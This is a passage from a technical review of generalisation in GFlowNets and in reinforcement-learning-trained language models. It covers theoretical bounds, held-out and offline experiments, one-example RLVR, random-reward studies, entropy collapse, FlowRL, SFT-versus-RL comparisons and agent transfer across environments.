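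If the agent can still act, it will correct some of these errors more easily than others. With $Z=16$, it builds D in three quarters of its episodes and soon finds that the reward is only 4. With $Z$ close to 4, it almost never builds D, so training on its own trajectories may not correct the error. GFlowNet training often includes some random actions, which make the agent more likely to build D. With a fixed dataset, the agent cannot correct either error.

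A second ambiguity arises when an object can be reached by several paths, because its reward does not determine how the flow divides between them. In the bag task, all the flow to the mixed bag could pass through the red block. The agent would then start with red two thirds of the time, and the three finished bags would still be equally likely. Fixing the backward policy determines this division, but not the reward of an object that the agent has never seen.

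### What the theory guarantees

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*, relate the training loss to the accuracy of the finished sampler. They measure accuracy with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are equal. If $p$ is the learned distribution over objects and $p^\star$ the correct one, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^\star)+\mathrm{KL}(p^\star\|\,p)\;\le\;c\,\sqrt{2\,C\,\mathcal L},$$

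where $\mathcal L$ is half the average squared log-ratio on the training distribution and $c$ is at most 2 for trajectory balance. The coverage factor $C$ is large if the forward and backward probabilities disagree on trajectories that are rare in training. With $c=2$, $C=10$ and $\mathcal L=0.0005$, the bound is 0.2. In the four-object example with $Z=4$, the loss is zero, but the two probabilities disagree on D, which never occurs in training. $C$ is then infinite, and the bound guarantees nothing.

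Yu (2025), in *Secrets of GFlowNets' Learning Behavior*, estimates how many trajectories a GFlowNet needs. With $|S|$ states, trajectories of at most $L$ steps, an acceptable error of $\varepsilon$ and a failure probability of $\delta$, the number is of order

$$\frac{|S|\,L\,\log(|S|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

For a million states, ten steps, an error of 0.1 and a failure probability of 5%, this is about 17 billion if the constant is 1. The theorem assumes that every state keeps appearing in training with probability at least a constant divided by $|S|$. It therefore describes how long an agent takes to learn about objects it keeps visiting, and does not apply to objects it never sees. Hu and colleagues point out that Yu also analyses a different loss from the usual one.

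Krichel and colleagues prove a bound that guarantees a small loss on the ideal policy's trajectories if the loss is small on the agent's own. But the proof assumes that $Z$ is known, and in the four-object example, knowing that $Z=8$ would already determine D's probability.

### Graphs held back from training

Experiments can leave objects unseen in two ways. Some hold out certain objects, so the network never trains on their rewards. In others, the agent is allowed to build any object but has explored only part of the space.

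Atanackovic and Bengio used the first kind of test on their small coloured graphs, holding back families of related graphs that made up about 10% of the total. They used three alternative rewards of increasing difficulty. The first depends on the number of nodes of each colour, the second on whether nodes have an even number of neighbours of the opposite colour, and the third on the presence of tightly connected groups of nodes that mostly share a colour.

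They first asked whether a network could represent the correct solution. They calculated the true flows by working backwards from every graph's reward, then trained networks to predict the flows or the forward policy by supervised learning. The networks generalised well to held-out graphs, and their overall distributions were sometimes more accurate than those of GFlowNets trained online with access to every graph.

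This test gave the networks information that a GFlowNet would not have, because the flow through a partial graph includes the rewards of every graph that can grow from it, including held-out ones. In the four-object example, this would be like giving the network the correct probability of one half for the branch to D. The result shows that networks can learn these functions, but it does not show that they can infer them from the rewards of seen objects.

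Atanackovic and Bengio ran a second experiment to investigate why the functions are learnable. Networks fitted the true forward policy quickly, but made almost no progress at first when the targets were random numbers, which they had to memorise. The researchers then shuffled the rewards among the graphs and calculated the correct policy for the shuffled rewards. Networks fitted this policy more slowly than the original, but without the long initial delay. Some of the regularity therefore comes from how graphs are built from one another. The experiment measured how quickly networks fitted training data, so it provides only indirect evidence about unseen graphs.

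### Accurate rewards from a poor sampler

Atanackovic and Bengio also trained GFlowNets offline. They drew finished graphs from a dataset and created trajectories by working back to the start through randomly chosen earlier states. With the two harder rewards, some ways of drawing the graphs produced policies that did not learn the right distribution even when the dataset contained every graph, so missing data cannot explain those failures. In an online version, mixing the agent's policy with one that built all graphs about equally often could also hurt learning, sometimes even when the second policy's share was small.

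The same networks still estimated rewards reasonably well, including those of held-out graphs. In this environment the agent may stop at any graph, so the network implies a reward for each one:

$$\hat R(s)=F(s)\,P_F(\text{stop}\,|\,s).$$

This estimate uses the network's outputs for one graph only, but the probability of building that graph depends on the policy's choices along every path to it, so errors at earlier steps also affect it. Although offline training caused trouble in some tasks, offline GFlowNets learned the distribution adequately in a small grid and in a task with short binary strings.

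The researchers also checked whether offline GFlowNets ranked held-out graphs correctly. For comparison, they trained an ordinary network to predict rewards directly. The table shows rank correlations with the true rewards, where 1 is a perfect ranking.

| Reward | Reward predictor, all held-out | GFlowNet, all held-out | Reward predictor, top 100 | GFlowNet, top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.24 |
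| Neighbours | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Groups | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.67 |

The GFlowNets, trained with trajectory balance, ranked unseen graphs almost as well as the direct predictor. But a good ranking does not determine how much total probability unseen graphs should get. A network could rank two unseen graphs correctly and still give them a combined probability of 5% or 95%. Atanackovic and Bengio did not run a held-out test of ordinary online training, because an online agent can build the held-out graphs itself.

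### What the network takes as input

A network's inductive bias depends partly on its inputs and outputs. Most GFlowNets take a partial object and output a score for each action. In *Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training*, Shen, Bengio and colleagues (2023) instead give the network both the current object and a possible next one, and score the pair. If adding a certain block usually helped in training, the standard design may favour adding it to any similar object. Scoring pairs requires more computation, but the score can also depend on what the resulting object would look like.

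Shen and colleagues counted the training rounds needed for the average reward of the agent's samples to match the correct average. The new design cut this number from about 19,400 to 9,900 in one molecule task and from 20,600 to 8,900 in a task of filling bags with letters, but the number rose from 4,700 to 5,600 in a second molecule task. In two DNA tasks, neither design reached the correct average, and their final results were about the same. These figures are uncertain because each task had only three runs, and the standard error of the 9,900 is about 4,900.

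These tests involve incomplete exploration, because the agent could obtain the reward of any object it built. They also compare only average rewards, which can be correct even if individual objects have the wrong probabilities. Incomplete exploration does not explain every shortfall. In one DNA task, ordinary trajectory balance drew 800,000 samples from a space of 65,536 strings, but its average reward still ended 2% too low.

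How flow is divided between paths may also affect generalisation. Suppose two good DNA strings of eight letters share a block of four, and the agent builds strings by adding letters at either end. Sending more flow through the shared block could help the agent find other good strings that contain it. If the backward policy removes letters from either end at random, only 6 of every 16 paths to a string pass through the block when it is in the middle, and 1 of 16 when it is at one end. Shen and colleagues developed a backward policy that favours parts common to high-reward objects. Adding it let the agent reach the correct average in the first DNA task, but lowered the result in the second from 80% of the correct average to 73%.

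### Objects longer than those seen

Krichel and colleagues used grids in which the agent starts in one corner, raises one coordinate by 1 at each step, and can stop anywhere. The finished object is the cell where it stops. In one set of tests, on grids from 8 by 8 to 30 by 30, they hid the rewards of about three quarters of the cells, chosen at random. Detailed balance reconstructed the full distribution slightly better than trajectory balance. Krichel and colleagues suggest that learning a flow for every state helps, but have not tested this explanation separately.

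Cells beyond a certain distance may have no visible neighbours, unlike randomly hidden cells, which usually do. To test length generalisation, the researchers prevented the agent from finishing any object that took more than a set number of steps. With a limit of seven, a GFlowNet trained with detailed balance placed the unseen high-reward regions correctly. In another test, with a limit of 12, it did worse on distant cells (with a coordinate of 14 or 15). At the limit, the network has to assign a probability to continuing without any data on the rewards further on, which is the same ambiguity as with object D. Both tests used small grids with a simple pattern of rewards, so they are weak evidence about whether a GFlowNet trained on small molecules could build good large ones.

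### Offline training from recorded trajectories

When measuring a reward requires a laboratory experiment, the agent may have only a fixed dataset. A common approach is to fit a reward predictor to the data and let a GFlowNet train online against it. The predictor can be wrong about unfamiliar objects, and the GFlowNet then learns to build the ones it overrates. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Proxy*, avoid such a predictor with a method called TD-GFN, which they first released in 2025. It uses the recorded construction steps as follows:

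1. Sample recorded trajectories in proportion to their final rewards, so that good ones appear more often.
2. Train a classifier to distinguish the steps in these trajectories from the steps of a policy that imitates them. Its output gives a score to every possible step, including steps absent from the data.
3. Remove steps with very low scores from the set of allowed actions.
4. Sample recorded objects in proportion to reward, and build new paths to them backwards, favouring steps with high scores.
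5. Train the GFlowNet on these paths with the recorded rewards.

The scores affect which paths the agent trains on, but errors in them do not change the reward of any object. Removing steps can make some objects impossible to build. If those objects hold 5% of the total reward, even a perfectly trained policy will give their 5% of the probability to other objects.

The researchers tested TD-GFN on a four-dimensional grid with 4,096 positions and 16 separate regions of high reward. One dataset of 150 trajectories covered 12 of the regions, and another of 1,500 trajectories, from a policy trained to prefer low rewards, covered only six. With both datasets, TD-GFN found all 16 regions sooner than the alternatives and matched the correct distribution more closely. Objects in the missing regions were strictly unseen, since training used only recorded rewards. However, finding a region requires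 building only one object there, which is much easier than giving the region the right probability.

In a molecule task, the dataset held 1,500 trajectories from a partly trained GFlowNet. The researchers drew 5,000 molecules from each method and averaged the rewards of the best 1,000. TD-GFN scored 6.81, compared with 6.50 for the policy that produced the data, 6.64 for a GFlowNet trained against a reward predictor, and 6.80 for a GFlowNet that could query the true reward function. Because these scores measure only the quality of the best molecules, they don't show whether a method sampled all molecules in proportion to reward.

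The recorded trajectories may also contain information beyond their 1,500 rewards. The policy that produced them had already learned from the rewards of other molecules, and its choice of steps reflects what it learned. Trajectories from a policy without that training might be less informative about unseen molecules.

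## Language models trained by reinforcement learning on few examples

Agents trained in only a few mazes or game levels usually did poorly in new ones. By contrast, after reinforcement learning on a single maths problem, some pretrained language models solve about twice as many unfamiliar problems as before, largely because of abilities they already had.

### One problem, many trajectories

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In reinforcement learning terms, the prompt is the starting state, each token is an action, and the finished response is a trajectory. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model samples several responses to each prompt, and a program gives a reward of 1 to responses with the right final answer and 0 to the others.

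Most of the studies below use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a variant of PPO that has no critic. It compares each response with the others in its group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

If two of eight responses are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The update makes the tokens of the correct responses more likely and those of the wrong responses less likely. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the rewards contribute nothing to the update.

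A single prompt can therefore supply any number of trajectories, but it is still only one context.

### Training on a single problem

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model already specialised in mathematics. Their main example was the problem of finding the wind speed that produces a given pressure on a sail. They filled each batch with 128 copies of this problem and sampled eight responses per copy, or 1,024 per step.

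The problem was not hard for the model. Before training, it usually reached the last step, which was to find the cube root of 2,048, and 57.8% of its answers were 12.7, which is correct to one decimal place. The answer key gave 12.8, which is slightly wrong.

The table compares this training with several alternatives by the percentage of problems solved on six benchmarks. "Example in prompt" means the prompt included the sail problem and a solution the model had generated, with no training. "Format reward" means training on the sail problem with a reward for any answer the checker could parse, right or wrong.

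| Benchmark | Before | Example in prompt | Format reward | One problem | 1,209 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 36.0 | 59.0 | 65.4 | 72.8 | 73.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 6.7 | 8.3 | 8.8 | 15.4 | 17.1 |
| AMC 2023 | 28.1 | 34.7 | 43.8 | 51.6 | 50.6 |
| Minerva Math | 8.1 | 19.9 | 22.1 | 29.8 | 32.4 |
| OlympiadBench | 22.2 | 25.6 | 31.6 | 33.5 | 33.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 4.6 | 5.4 | 3.8 | 7.1 | 8.3 |
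| Average | 17.6 | 25.5 | 29.2 | 35.0 | 35.9 |

Training on one problem worked almost as well as training on 1,209. The researchers chose that problem by first training on all 1,209 and ranking them by how much the model's accuracy on each varied, so the selection still depended on the full dataset. But the choice was not critical, since training on most of the other problems they tried raised the MATH500 score by about 30 points or more. The trained models' scores are somewhat inflated because they come from the checkpoint with the best average on these same benchmarks.

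Training accuracy on the sail problem approached 100% within 100 steps, but the average test score rose another 3.4 points by step 1,540. When the model was trained on a geometry problem instead, the average test score rose 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. Overfitting on the sail problem appeared only after about 1,400 steps, or 1.4 million responses. The model then mixed its correct calculation for that problem with unintelligible text in several languages, but its responses to test problems remained readable and it still solved 74% of MATH500.

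Wang and colleagues include a term in the training loss that rewards action entropy, so the model keeps varying its tokens. Adding it raised the best MATH500 score from 70.8% to 74.8%. Without it, test performance improved little after step 150. They conjecture that the reward keeps the model's reasoning correct while the entropy term makes it try different approaches, but they have not tested this rigorously.

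### New skill or existing ability

Training with the format reward alone produced two thirds of the average gain from one-problem training, 11.6 of 17.4 points. Before training, only 60% of the model's MATH500 responses put an answer in the box that the checker looks for, and about 40% ended in repetition. A second language model that looked for correct answers anywhere in the responses found almost the same success rates as the checker, both before and after training, so better formatting did more than make existing answers readable. Training on the problem with its answer scored 5.8 points higher on average than training with the format reward, so rewarding correct answers had some additional effect.

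Training with the entropy term alone, with no reward, raised the MATH500 score from 36.0% to 63.4% in 20 steps. With further training, the responses became random and the score fell to zero. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early gain also came from better formatting.

The effect of a wrong answer key depended on whether the model could learn to give that answer. When the key was 4, the model learned to give it, and its best MATH500 score was 57.0%. When the key was an enormous number that the model never guessed, the score was 64.4%, close to the result of training on entropy alone.

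Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat prompting the original model with a few worked examples. Training on one problem does, though sometimes only by a small margin. With the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a prompt containing one trajectory, the sail problem and its solution, raised the average score from 22.4% to 37.4%, while training on the problem raised it to 40.2%. Because prompting does not change the network, its large gain suggests that the model already had most of the ability.

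The effect also depends on the model. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct improved only from 17.5% to 19.0% when trained on one problem, and to 19.8% when trained on all 1,209. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one carefully chosen maths problem also improved reasoning in physics, chemistry and biology.

### Random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced correct rewards with random ones. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 with random rewards and 29.1 with correct ones. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) notes that Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and that the gains largely vanished on AIME 2025.

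There are several competing explanations for why reinforcement learning with random rewards works with Qwen 2.5. GRPO limits how much each update can change a token's probability, and Shao and colleagues argue that this limit favours behaviour the model already prefers. For Qwen, that behaviour includes writing code as part of its reasoning. According to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, the share of responses with code rose from about 65% to over 90%, and code use was associated with higher accuracy.

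Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspect instead that Qwen's original training data included the benchmark problems. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems word for word when given the first 60% of each problem, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a new benchmark that Qwen could not have memorised, training gave stable gains only when the rewards were correct.

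Memorised benchmarks cannot be the whole explanation, because *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found gains on newly generated arithmetic problems. The study trained two versions of the OLMo-2 7B model on the same stored responses with the same random rewards, 16 times for each set of responses. One version came from the end of general pretraining and the other from slightly later, after some training on higher-quality data. On responses written by the later version, the earlier one gained 2.9 points on average and the later one 13.7. Since the responses and rewards were the same, the difference must come from the models.

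The average gains are a better guide than the best ones. On responses written by the earlier version, one run raised the later version's score from 13.5% to 80.0%, but the average gain over 16 runs was 4.5 percentage points. With random rewards, there is no way to tell in advance which run will succeed, and picking it afterwards requires a test with correct answers.

### When answers become too uniform

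Training on many problems can also narrow a model's behaviour. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared Qwen3-4B-Base with a version trained by GRPO on a large set of maths problems. In 16 responses to a problem, the original model produced 15.6 distinct openings on average and the trained model produced 3.2. The trained model nearly always began with "Alright, I have this problem".

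Researchers call the underlying process entropy collapse. The model concentrates its probability on a few tokens, so its responses become alike. If it solves a problem with probability $p$, a group of eight responses gives no learning signal with probability

$$p^8+(1-p)^8.$$

For $p=0.5$ this is 0.8%, but for $p=0.01$ it is 92%. A model that has settled on one wrong approach to a problem will rarely produce the correct response it needs to learn from.

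Simple countermeasures have had limited success. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) describes evidence that sampling at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, delays the collapse without preventing it. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about an entropy bonus of fixed size. The bonus did help in training on a single problem, where it was meant to keep the model varying its responses to a problem it had already solved.

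*UloRL* (2025) tested a more selective remedy, which skips tokens in correct responses that the model already predicts with high probability. Reinforcing these tokens lowers entropy. For example, if a model chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.33. Raising the likely token to 0.95 lowers the entropy to 0.20, while raising the unlikely one to 0.2 increases it to 0.50. Entropy gradually fell in all three models tested under ordinary training, but it rose when training skipped these tokens.

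Zhang and colleagues also measured how many problems the models solved, which matters because higher entropy does not guarantee better answers. They let the original model write each response but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed, at about 4% of positions. On 120 problems from the AIME, a US mathematics competition, the original model solved 10.0% of problems per attempt, the trained model 19.3% and the combination 18.4%. Just forcing the original model to begin with "Alright" raised its score to 13.2%.

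The combination kept more of the original model's variety. With 256 attempts per problem, it solved 67.5% of the problems at least once, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. It runs both models for every token, so it is more useful for analysis than for practical use.

### FlowRL

FlowRL changes the training objective so that the model keeps several good solutions. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, adapt the trajectory balance loss of GFlowNets to language models. The target is

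$$\pi(y|x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{\beta \hat r(x,y)},$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ a response, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the original model, $\hat r$ the reward rescaled within its group, and $\beta=15$.

Suppose the original model uses one correct method 30% of the time, another correct method 10% of the time, and fails otherwise. Both methods earn the same reward, so FlowRL's target keeps their three-to-one ratio, giving them about 75% and 25% of the probability and wrong responses almost none. A policy that only maximises reward could use the first method every time and score just as well. However, GRPO can include a penalty for moving away from the original model, and maximising reward with that penalty has an optimum of the same form as FlowRL's target. FlowRL's results may therefore depend on its loss and settings as much as on its target.

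Long responses made the original loss unstable, so Zhu and colleagues divide log-probabilities by the response length $|y|$:

$$\Big(\log Z(x)+\tfrac{1}{|y|}\log \pi(y|x)-\beta\hat r(x,y)-\tfrac{1}{|y|}\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\Big)^2.$$

As in other GFlowNets, the network also learns $Z$. An additional weight corrects for responses from a slightly older policy. Dividing by length gives the reward more influence on long responses, so even a perfect fit would no longer match the target exactly.

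The Qwen2.5 models were trained on a large collection of maths problems, so this experiment does not test learning from few prompts. The table shows average scores on the same six benchmarks as before.

| Model | Before | PPO | GRPO | FlowRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.0 | 32.0 | 32.5 | 35.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.7 | 43.3 | 38.3 | 48.4 |

FlowRL did not outperform GRPO on every benchmark; on AMC 2023, the 7B model scored 54.5% with FlowRL and 64.5% with GRPO. The baselines may also have been weak, since the 32B model scored lower on Minerva Math after GRPO training than before it. A language model rated the variety of FlowRL's solutions nearly twice as high as that of PPO's. This greater variety gave only a small advantage on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, where FlowRL solved 56.3% of problems at least once in 16 attempts and PPO solved 54.5%.

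### Imitation and reinforcement under changed rules

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) tested models under rules that differed from those in training, whereas new maths problems keep the same rules. It compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to reproduce example responses, much like behaviour cloning. In a card game, a Llama model with 11 billion parameters had to combine four numbers to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model trained with compass directions and had to use "left" and "right" in the test. The prompt always stated the current rule.

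Other tests changed the colour of the cards or moved the navigation task from New York to other cities. Both kinds of training started from the same lightly fine-tuned model and used the same amount of computation. The table gives success rates in percent, except in the rows for changed directions, which give the accuracy of individual steps.

| Change in the test | Before | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
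|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card values, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Directions, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Directions, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Card colour | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| New cities | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

The models trained on many hands of cards and many routes, but on few rules and visual conditions. With only one rule in training, neither SFT nor reinforcement learning had examples that distinguished following the stated rule from always applying the familiar one. SFT made the models much worse at following the new rule. Reinforcement learning may have preserved this ability because it reinforces responses the model produces, but its gains in the card game were small.

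The advantage also depended on the number of checking rounds and the amount of prior SFT. During reinforcement learning, the model could revise its answer after feedback from a checker. In the text version of the card game, ten rounds of checking improved the score under the new rule by 6.0 points, compared with 0.5 points for one round. Reinforcement learning failed without any prior SFT because the model's answers were too disorganised to earn rewards. It also could not restore performance under the new rule after too much SFT.

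*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) examines the training data and proposes filtering the examples to make SFT generalise better. It also notes that relatively small models can reason better after SFT on a stronger model's responses than after reinforcement learning. The comparison between SFT and RL therefore depends on which examples SFT uses as well as the training method.

### Agents in new environments

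A language model can also act as an agent that reads observations, issues commands and receives a reward at the end of a task. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained such agents with GRPO in one environment at a time and tested them in four others. The environments were a shopping site, a search engine, a crafting game, a simulated household and a grid world. Each provided many tasks, so only the number of training environments was small.

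The table shows average scores for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

| Training environment | Same environment, before | Same environment, after | Average change in the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (shopping) | 28.6 | 86.5 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA (search) | 31.2 | 46.1 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft (crafting) | 33.6 | 80.9 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld (household) | 26.6 | 92.0 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI (grid world) | 67.0 | 88.8 | −3.2 |

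Agents transferred well between tasks within an environment. Training only on easy WebShop tasks raised success on the hard ones from 17.4% to 77.5%. Gains in other environments were much smaller, and some agents got worse. After training in BabyAI, the agent's WebShop score fell from 28.6 to 10.3. Xi and colleagues attribute this to BabyAI listing the valid actions at every step, which the agent came to rely on. However, the same training raised the smaller 3-billion-parameter model's WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4.

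Training in several environments worked better. An agent trained in WebShop and then in TextCraft scored 82.5 in TextCraft, slightly more than an agent trained only in TextCraft, and its WebShop score barely fell. Training in all five environments one after another worked about as well as training on a mix of them. These results show that one agent can learn several environments without forgetting the earlier ones, but the five-environment tests did not include a new environment.

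Learning to predict the environment may also help agents generalise. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) trained an agent in ALFWorld both to choose actions and to predict their results. Compared with GRPO alone, this raised success in unseen ALFWorld households from 66.7% to 76.3%. It also raised success in WebShop from 5.7% to 10.8%, still far below the 60.6% that GRPO achieved when trained there directly. Shuffling or randomising the results that the agent had to predict removed most or all of the benefit within ALFWorld, so the agent needed accurate information about the environment.

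*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) found broader transfer in a language model that predicts how environments respond but does not act in them. Reinforcement learning on command-line data alone raised its score from 32.8 to 47.0 on that kind of data, from 52.0 to 63.5 on software engineering and from 20.2 to 32.0 on search. Predicting a search engine's response is a different skill from deciding what to search for, so these gains may not carry over to an agent's actions.
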